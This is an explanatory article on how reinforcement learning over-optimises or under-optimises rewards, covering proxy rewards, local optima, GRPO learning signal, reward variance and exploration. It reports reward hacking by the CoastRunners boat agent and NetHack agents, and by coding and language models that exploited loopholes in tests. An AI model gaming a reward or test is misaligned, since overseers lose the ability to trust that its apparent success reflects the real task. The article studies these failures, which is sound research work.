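# Over-optimisation and under-optimisation of rewards in reinforcement learning

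## The two ways of failing to optimise a reward

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, such as Go players, robot controllers and language models, by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, a number that scores what the program does, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the program to raise that number. Over-optimisation happens when the algorithm searches harder than the quality of the reward justifies and finds behaviour that scores well but does the wrong thing. Under-optimisation happens when it searches too weakly and settles on poor behaviour, although the same reward would score other behaviour much higher.

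### The training loop

At each moment the program, or agent, faces a state: the pieces on a board, the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, the text of a question. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The rule that chooses the actions is the policy. In current systems it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

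G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The goal of training is to raise the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce. Language models are often trained in a simpler setting, where the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a single reward arrives at the end.

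In each training step, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the reward function scores them, and the optimiser changes the network slightly to make the actions in the high-scoring rollouts more probable. The changed policy then produces the next batch. Nobody shows the agent a correct answer, and all its data come from its own current behaviour, so the optimiser cannot reinforce anything the policy never tries.

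### Proxy reward and true reward

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they give the optimiser a proxy reward in place of the true reward. They can usually measure the true reward only with a test that takes more resources. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between the two rewards with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms by 2 to 1. If the designer forgets only the kitchen, so that the attic and bedroom earn 1 point each, then whenever one set of rooms earns more points than another, the owner values it at least as much.

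Proxies tend to look sound because designers judge them on ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes under normal driving. That correlation can break once a policy optimises speed. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when the policy ends up with less true reward than the ordinary behaviour they started from.

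How much such an error matters depends on optimisation strength, meaning how widely and how long the optimiser searches. The simplest optimiser to reason about is best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a model with five possible responses. One is poor, appears in 0.5% of draws, and gets the top proxy score by mistake. Best-of-n selects this response whenever it is drawn, which happens about 2% of the time with four draws and more than 99% of the time with a thousand.

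Entropy and KL divergence also describe what training does to a policy. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the options, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Three equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have 0.64. A policy with very low entropy almost never tries alternatives. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. It is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the new probability of each option and q the old one. Moving from three equally likely actions to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.46. If a later update moves the 0.8 from the first action to the second, the entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence from the policy just before that update is 1.46.

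### What happens to the two rewards during training

In over-optimisation, the true reward and the proxy rise together early in training, because early improvements are mostly real. The true reward then levels off and falls while the proxy keeps rising, so training looks successful to anyone who tracks only the proxy. Wahi's five-response model shows this pattern by calculation rather than experiment. As n grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while the proxy approaches its maximum of 1. Researchers have also measured this rise and fall in trained models.

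In an under-optimised run, the proxy rises a little, or not at all, and then goes flat, and the true reward goes flat with it. A run that has no more to gain looks much the same. The run is under-optimised if better behaviour exists by the proxy's own measure, and one usually learns this only when another run finds that behaviour. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) records a search over training settings for HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, that raised the score from 3512 to 7622. A larger network took it to 5000, several smaller changes took it to 6242, and the final increase came from more exploration at the start and a wider spread of actions. Someone who had stopped at 3512 might well have taken that for the limit of the task. The log lists about 69 failed experiments, and many changes dropped the score to between 1700 and 1900.

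A flat curve can mean a plateau or a local optimum, which call for different responses. On a plateau, improvement is possible, but the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of improvement, is nearly zero. Most optimisers move the network's parameters by a step proportional to the gradient, so the steps are tiny too. Poor policies often lie in such regions, according to *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020), and *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) warns that gradient ascent can take a very long time to leave them.

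At a local optimum, every small change makes the score worse, so further training of the same kind keeps the policy where it is. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a local optimum in Continuous Mountain Car, a control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach a flag. Reaching the flag earns 100 points, and each use of the engine subtracts a little from the score. Until the car first reaches the flag, standing still scores best among the policies it has tried. A standard algorithm with random noise on its actions reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials. A search that ignored the reward and tried varied policies reached it in about 3,900 steps on average.

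### The boat and the cheetah

Alex Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google, describes both failures in the 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The essay retells one case that was already well known and adds a stranger one.

A well-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets beside the course, not for progress along it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than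 is possible by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) notes that the points for targets changed the optimal policy itself, so a perfect optimiser would have circled too. The fault was also not visible in the scoring rule alone, since Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon or with its targets placed differently.

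The second case, HalfCheetah, is a two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards. Colas and colleagues give its usual reward as forward velocity at each step minus 0.1 times the squared size of the motor commands. In Irpan's example, the robot ended up on its back, pushing itself along the ground. Irpan calls the following explanation his "best guess".

1. Random movements showed that falling forward scores better than standing still, because a fall has some forward velocity.
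2. The optimiser made falling more probable, until the robot fell forward consistently.
3. From there, one burst of force turned the fall into a flip, which scored a bit more. The optimiser reinforced that as well.
4. The robot now spent its time on its back. Shuffling forward from that position was a small change with an immediate gain. Getting up and learning to run was a long sequence of changes, and the first attempts would have scored less than shuffling.

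Each change in the cheetah robot's behaviour increased its reward, so training did not reverse these changes. The environment also contributed, because an episode lasts 1,000 steps and does not end when the robot falls, so a robot on its back keeps earning reward. Unlike the boat, the cheetah could have earned more under the same reward by behaving differently.

In practice, the reward can still be partly at fault, and other researchers have dealt with the upside-down cheetah by changing the task. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) gave more weight to the robot's tilt and ended a run when the tilt passed 90 degrees. The running objective in *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) penalises tilting and a low torso.

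Irpan thought the cheetah was the more typical of the two. "Reward hacking is the exception", he wrote, and poor local optima were much more common. He based this judgement, made in February 2018, on practical experience rather than a count, and it concerned agents that mostly began with random behaviour. At that time, agents routinely failed to learn. In his own tests on balancing a pendulum, a very easy task, three of ten runs failed although only the random seed differed.

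The balance has probably shifted towards over-optimisation since then. Two years later Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of Irpan's problems and were better at escaping bad local optima. In 2026 Dharna and colleagues called unexpected behaviour of this sort commonplace in modern AI. In *SpecBench* (2026), three coding models from late 2025 hacked the reward in roughly 70 to 84% of cases on one set of programming tasks. A comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points to reinforcement learning as a cause: the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use test, while R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. That is only one model family, and the survey calls the evidence suggestive. A likely reason for the shift is that language models are already very capable when reinforcement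 learning starts, so the search less often fails early. Still, none of these figures compares the two failures on the same runs, and *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) found that the gaits a four-legged robot learns by itself can still be local optima.

### Why the two failures are not opposites

A single scale from under-optimisation to over-optimisation, with a safe level in between, describes neither failure accurately.

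A weak optimiser can do harm if the loophole lies close to where it starts. Wahi scores his five responses with a second proxy, which mistakenly gives 0.90 to a worthless response that the model already produces half the time. Even the weakest selection, which draws two responses and keeps the one with the higher score, then picks the worthless response 75% of the time and lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The KL divergence is less than 0.2, so a check on how far the policy had moved would show very little.

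A strong optimiser is harmless when the reward ranks behaviour correctly. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the proxy does no harm however strongly it is optimised, because the order is right. Winning or losing a two-player game is a real example of a harmless reward. The program AlphaGo, which was optimised very strongly for winning, played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players first suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped to win the game. Few tasks have such a reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy may be any rule at all, including rules that mix actions at random, a proxy is entirely safe only when it orders policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

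The same task can also show both failures. HalfCheetah got stuck on its back when the search was poor. Skalse and colleagues note that with a better search, it learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A policy can also get stuck on an exploit if the exploit is a local optimum.

Most changes that help the search find good behaviour also help it find loopholes. These include more exploration, larger networks, more rollouts and longer training. Even without further training, more room to search can widen the gap between apparent and real success. In *SpecBench*, this gap grew from 26.4% to 57.8% when agents had 100 steps for a task instead of 10. Making the reward easier to learn from also helps the search find both good behaviour and loopholes. Irpan described the difficulty as writing a reward that encourages the right behaviour "while still being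 learnable". The dungeon game NetHack is an example. Its goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but agents achieve it so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

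## Checking that the starting policy can learn from the reward

Even with a correct reward, training can stall if the starting policy rarely produces the behaviour that earns it, such as retrieving the amulet in NetHack. A designer can check for this before training by sampling rollouts from the starting policy and seeing how much their rewards differ.

### Why a rare good option gets almost no push

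The simplest case has one situation and a few options, each with a known reward r. The policy stores one adjustable number θ for each option, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

The average reward is J = Σ_b π_b r_b. Raising θ_a increases π_a at a rate of π_a(1 − π_a) and lowers the probability of every other option b at a rate of π_a π_b. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient:

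dJ/dθ_a = π_a r_a − π_a Σ_b π_b r_b = π_a(r_a − J)

The term r_a − J is the option's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the policy's current average. The gradient multiplies the advantage by the option's probability, so a step barely raises the probability of an excellent option that the policy almost never chooses. In the following example, J is 0.301, and the last column gives the probabilities after one step of size 1.

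| Option | Probability | Reward | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.00097 |
| Mediocre | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.1194 | 0.656 |
| Worst | 0.399 | 0 | −0.1201 | 0.343 |

Training pushes the mediocre option up about 170 times as strongly as the best one. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best option even loses probability.

A policy's starting probabilities can matter more than its starting average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the best option within 100 steps. They also tried swapping the first two probabilities, which barely changed the starting average reward (from 0.153 to 0.149). The policy then moved to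 the option worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a mediocre option can delay training arbitrarily long if the best option's initial probability is low enough. In their simulations, the best option was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre option and stagnated there. When they introduced an error into the reward by scoring the mediocre option at −1 too, the policy went straight to the best one.

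### Plateaus that look like local optima

Those 7,000 steps were a plateau, since the policy eventually left it, although they would look like a local optimum on a reward curve. Theory suggests that many apparent local optima are also plateaus. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study tabular softmax policies, which have a separate θ for every action in every state. They prove that small steps along the exact gradient eventually bring such a policy to the best possible return, if training episodes can start in any state. The exact gradient is an average over everything the policy might do, rather than an estimate from a sample of rollouts.

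The theorem does not specify how long this takes. For the single-state case, Mei and colleagues show that after t steps the policy falls short of the best reward by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best option at any point in training. If c is 0.001, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 10 million steps. Actual training may be much faster, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the shortfall.

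Learning can take far longer when there are many states, even if the policy starts with equal probabilities. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct a task with at most three actions per state in which good choices early on depend on good choices later. The states form a chain, and the time each main state needs is roughly the time needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and the next two in that sequence take 5.6 million and 13 billion. They designed the task to be a hard case, not a typical one. They also note that natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the softmax's distortion of step sizes, avoids this growth. For large language models, however, its exact form would require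 inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters.

The condition on starting states matters too. If every episode starts at one end of a long chain and the reward lies at the other, the gradient is almost zero for a policy that seldom moves the right way. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. In a chain of about 600 states, if the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ even though the policy is far from optimal. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain with a manageable number of samples, so the difficulty comes from relying on the gradient.

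The tabular guarantee does not apply to neural networks, because they share parameters between states and an improvement in one state can damage behaviour in another. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that even a simple class of policies with shared parameters can have exponentially many local optima in the worst case. The cheetah on its back may have been at a local optimum or on a very long plateau.

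### How often the rollouts include a success

A real optimiser has only a limited number of rollouts from which to estimate the gradient, so it matters how often they include a success. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that G rollouts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

If the starting policy succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 6.2% with 64. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 rollouts. Success rates can easily be this low on long tasks. For example, a policy that gets each of ten necessary steps right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts.

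Many current methods for training language models also compare the rollouts with one another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each response the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose one response out of 16 is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct response has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.26. The optimiser makes the correct response more probable and the wrong ones slightly less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The group therefore contributes nothing to learning from the reward. The same happens if all 16 are correct.

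*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of a group without signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table lists one minus this, which is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate on the prompt | Mixed groups with 16 rollouts | Mixed groups with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
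| 0.99 | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Very easy prompts waste as many rollouts as very hard ones, but the model has little left to learn from the easy ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the problems a model most needs to learn from give it no signal.

A group without signal can still change the policy through other parts of the training objective. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model on only 190 mathematics problems, each of which it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy dominated the updates.

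Several methods avoid updating the policy on such groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards after sampling and fills the batch with other prompts, while GRESO uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts to skip. Both reduce the compute needed for training, but neither can produce a success on a prompt that the policy never solves.

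### Reward variance

Learned reward models seldom give two responses exactly the same score, so a run can have no identical groups and still learn very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this case. For a prompt x and responses y that the policy π generates, they define the reward variance as

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²]

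where E is the average over the policy's responses. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. With a pass-or-fail reward it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of one half and 0.001 at a success rate of 0.001. The same reward can therefore have a high variance under one policy and a low variance under another.

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but if the three responses are equally likely, the variance of the first set is 2,500 times lower.

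**The minimum training time.** An earlier result, by Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, limits the size of the gradient for a prompt to a constant times the cube root of the reward variance. They prove it for softmax language models however poor the average reward is, and extend it to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. That left open whether a tiny gradient might grow quickly once training began. The 2025 paper shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient cannot grow fast. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is then at least

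constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with responses from the starting policy. The constant depends on the desired gain, the response length, the strength of the KL penalty and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. A variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. Because this is only a minimum, a high variance does not guarantee fast training.

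Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. This model ranks all responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response much higher than everything else. Under that model, the true reward rises in a time inversely proportional to the good response's starting probability.

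At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are generally bad for training. The theorem also does not apply to best-of-n. That method uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

A third theorem implies that no ranking of reward models can be right for every starting policy. It uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to all others. One group of starting policies almost never produces the first model's high-scoring response, and another group almost never produces the second's. Each reward model trains policies quickly if they can already produce its high-scoring response and arbitrarily slowly otherwise, even though all the policies start with the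 same average true reward.

The last two theorems assume tabular policies, and all three assume exact gradients and very small steps. Experiments are needed to show whether the theorems describe ordinary training.

### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from Pythia's own responses and how many from UltraFeedback, a standard collection of responses by other models. They made a sixth proxy by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained Pythia three times with each reward, for six passes through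 the data each time.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate but flat | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
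| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The flat reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the proxy and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in the true reward, at −0.28 on Pythia's own responses and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the true gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them flat by design, so the exact values mean little. The negative sign for accuracy in particular depends on the choice of reward models.

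During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which has a lower variance than any of the five ordinary proxies. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on Pythia's own responses were especially prone to this.

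In a second experiment, with several starting policies and four publicly available reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the proxy reward. It was also inaccurate, and the true reward did not benefit. Variance therefore affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve the true reward.

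Multiplying all the scores by 10 would not solve the problem, even though it would raise the variance a hundredfold. When the real differences between responses are small, random error dominates the estimated gradient, and multiplication enlarges the error too. Razin, Wang and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. Optimisers that adjust their own step size do not help much either, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a low variance still contributes little compared with the others.

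### Three measurements before training

All three measurements can use the same set of rollouts from the starting policy. These rollouts should use the sampling settings planned for training, because the settings affect how varied the responses are.

The **success rate** should be measured separately for each prompt. Cai and colleagues draw 256 responses per problem, with three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to get its first correct answer. Their bands are 1 attempt, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, and no success within 256. A problem in the last band may still be solvable, because no success in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, a group of 16 responses would include a success roughly one time in six.

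The **reward variance** also has to come from responses to the same prompt. If a policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the variance across all responses is 0.25, the highest possible for a pass-or-fail reward. But the variance within each prompt is zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Comparing reward models requires first putting their scores on the same scale and checking their accuracy on the policy's own responses.

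The **share of prompts with mixed outcomes** is the fraction of prompts whose group of responses contains more than one reward value, at the group size planned for training. It is most useful for pass-or-fail rewards. With a learned reward model, the share is close to 100% whatever the policy does, because the scores nearly always differ a little. GRPO magnifies these differences, so two responses with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 get the same advantages as two with scores of 1 and 0. The share is also worth calculating separately for each type of task, because earlier work cited in *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that the rate of groups without signal differed drastically between tasks.

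When the share of mixed outcomes is low, a high success rate means that the tasks are too easy, and a low success rate means that the starting policy or the tasks need to change before training can work. It makes sense to repeat the measurements during training, because good values at the start may not last. In the three-option example above, the variance is 0.060 at first but falls to 0.0005 once the policy chooses the mediocre option 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1%.

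### Getting the first successes

**A better starting policy.** The most direct remedy is to start from a model that already succeeds sometimes, which can be the same model with different instructions. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) uses another model to revise a robot policy's instructions in light of earlier rollouts until some attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning can then start from those attempts, even on tasks where the original success rate was zero. On three tasks with real robots, the method tripled the average success rate in under an hour. It needed half as many rollouts as a standard algorithm that adds random noise to actions, and still reached a higher success rate. This approach takes little time, but it can only bring out behaviour the model is already capable of.

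**Demonstrations.** If no instruction produces a success, people or a stronger model can supply examples for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning starts. Imitation does not depend on reward variance, so it works where the reward gradient is close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found many prompts with low variance and poor rewards in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. A short phase of imitation solved the problem, while a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for entropy did not. On some datasets, with demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward that it reached with demonstrations for all of them.

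Those experiments used GPT-2 and T5, which are tiny by current standards, but newer work also finds that a few examples can help a lot. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues give the model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then train it with GRPO. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics and measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Their method raised this share by 9.8 percentage points over the models before training, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. They also select the difficulty of the training problems in each round, so the worked solutions may not account for the whole gain.

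**Easier tasks first.** A policy can also start on tasks it sometimes solves and move on to harder ones as it improves. Cai and colleagues do this by keeping enough solvable problems in the training set, since training only on unsolved ones would mostly produce groups in which every response fails. The approach relies on skills carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones. The order of tasks can affect when reward hacking begins.

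If no easier tasks are available, the designer can shorten the hard ones by giving the policy the beginning of a solution as a hint. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) does this for a recommendation system and chooses the hint length by testing the starting policy. By the end of training, only about 12% of groups in one setting and 17% in another lacked a signal. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) takes hints from smaller models instead of an expert. Some of these hints are misleading, which lowered the average reward during training. But more groups had mixed outcomes, especially early on, and the model learned to recover from most of the bad beginnings.

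Intermediate rewards are another way to credit early progress, but they can create loopholes. Shang and colleagues found that a policy may learn to achieve only partial success when full success is much rarer.

Demonstrations are the best-supported option for a policy that never succeeds, because they add behaviour that sampling would not find. Easier tasks take less effort if the policy already solves some of them. Either approach can fail even when it produces a usable signal. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to intervene, initially found no meaningful improvement from reinforcement learning and suggested that the cause might be too many groups with identical rewards. A further experiment substantially increased the usable signal, but performance stayed at the same plateau.

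## Exploring enough to leave a local optimum

Even with a clear learning signal, a policy can only learn by comparing the attempts it makes. Training also makes those attempts more alike, so the policy can settle on mediocre behaviour and stop producing the alternatives that would lead to something better. Exploration methods counter this by keeping the attempts varied or starting them from unfamiliar situations.

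### How a policy stops trying alternatives

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each worth 1. The policy produces the first in 30% of its attempts, the second in 10%, and a failure worth 0 in the other 60%. Both solutions have an advantage of 0.6, but the softmax gradient multiplies the advantage by the probability, so the first solution's gradient is three times as large. After ten steps of size 1, the probabilities are about 83% for the first solution, 9.5% for the second and 8% for failure. The second solution has become slightly less likely even though it always earns the full reward.

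That calculation uses the exact gradient. With a limited number of rollouts, the second solution can disappear altogether. A batch of eight attempts has a 43% chance of containing no example of it. When that happens, the optimiser makes the first solution more likely and the second less likely, so the next batch is even less likely to include the second. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in language models, where a solution that is slightly more likely at first appears more often, which makes it likelier still.

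Losing the second, rarer solution does no harm if the first works everywhere, but it matters if the second is better or if harder problems require it.

### Deceptive rewards

A reward is deceptive for a given starting policy if its gradient leads away from the best behaviour. A sparse reward, by contrast, gives almost no direction.

For example, a robot earns 10 for making two unusual moves in a row, loses 2 for making only one of them and gets 0 for making neither. If it makes each move with probability x, its average reward is

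J = 10x² − 2 · 2x(1 − x) = 14x² − 4x

The slope of J is 28x − 4, which is negative whenever x is below 1/7. A robot that starts at x = 0.1 learns to make the moves less and less often and settles at a reward of 0, while one that starts at x = 0.2 goes on to earn 10. Whether the reward is deceptive therefore depends on the starting policy. Continuous Mountain Car is deceptive in this way until the car first reaches the flag.

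### Exploration in games and control

An entropy bonus adds αH to the average reward, where H is the policy's entropy and α is a coefficient the designer chooses. For the robot at x = 0.1, the reward's slope is −1.2 and the bonus adds about 4.4α to it, so any α above roughly 0.27 turns the robot towards the better behaviour. The bonus takes almost no computation, but it also rewards randomness that serves no purpose, and the right coefficient can be hard to find.

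The usable range of the entropy coefficient α can be narrow for a language model. The model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a single choice gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the option's reward. If one token earns 1 and all others earn 0, the correct token gets 99.97% of the probability at α = 0.05 but only 13% at α = 0.1. Real training is more complicated, but it is similarly sensitive. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, note that a small coefficient does nothing and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. They therefore used an adaptive coefficient, which grows while entropy is below a target and shrinks while it is above.

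Raising the sampling temperature changes how the policy draws its attempts without changing the reward. The softmax divides every θ by the temperature T before converting it into a probability. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. A higher temperature also produces a larger share of poor attempts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that in language-model training, a higher temperature delays the loss of entropy but does not prevent it.

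Both methods vary one action at a time, so they rarely produce a long unfamiliar sequence. If each of the 20 actions in a sequence has a probability of 0.1, the policy completes the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts on average.

Count-based bonuses reward the policy for reaching unfamiliar states. A common form adds β/√N(s) to the reward, where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including the current one, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Exact counts are useless when almost every screen image is new, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) estimates them with a model of how familiar an image is. The paper tests the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to complete a long series of jumps and climbs before scoring any points. The agent explored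 15 of the first level's 24 rooms with the bonus, compared with 2 without it. This method requires training a second model, and the bonus can attract the agent to irrelevant novelty, such as a screen of constantly changing random noise.

Novelty search goes further and ignores the task's reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on a maze where the direct way towards the exit led into dead ends. Selecting robots for ending up somewhere new solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when selecting them for closeness to the exit. The method takes a lot of computation when new behaviours far outnumber useful ones.

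Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, addressed a different weakness. An agent may reach a promising place once and then fail to return because it keeps exploring on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It picks one, returns there by restoring the simulator's saved state, takes random actions from that point, and adds any new places to the archive. If the game includes some randomness, a second phase trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably. The method averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. It needed a suitable way to group similar screens and, in its original form, a simulator, because a real robot cannot be reset to a saved state. Giving a language model the beginning of a solution works on a similar principle.

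The simplest method is to train again with another random seed. In Irpan's pendulum test, three of ten runs failed. At that rate, three new runs would all fail 2.7% of the time. Three runs take three times the compute, and restarts do not help if every seed leads to the same local optimum.

### Entropy collapse in language-model training

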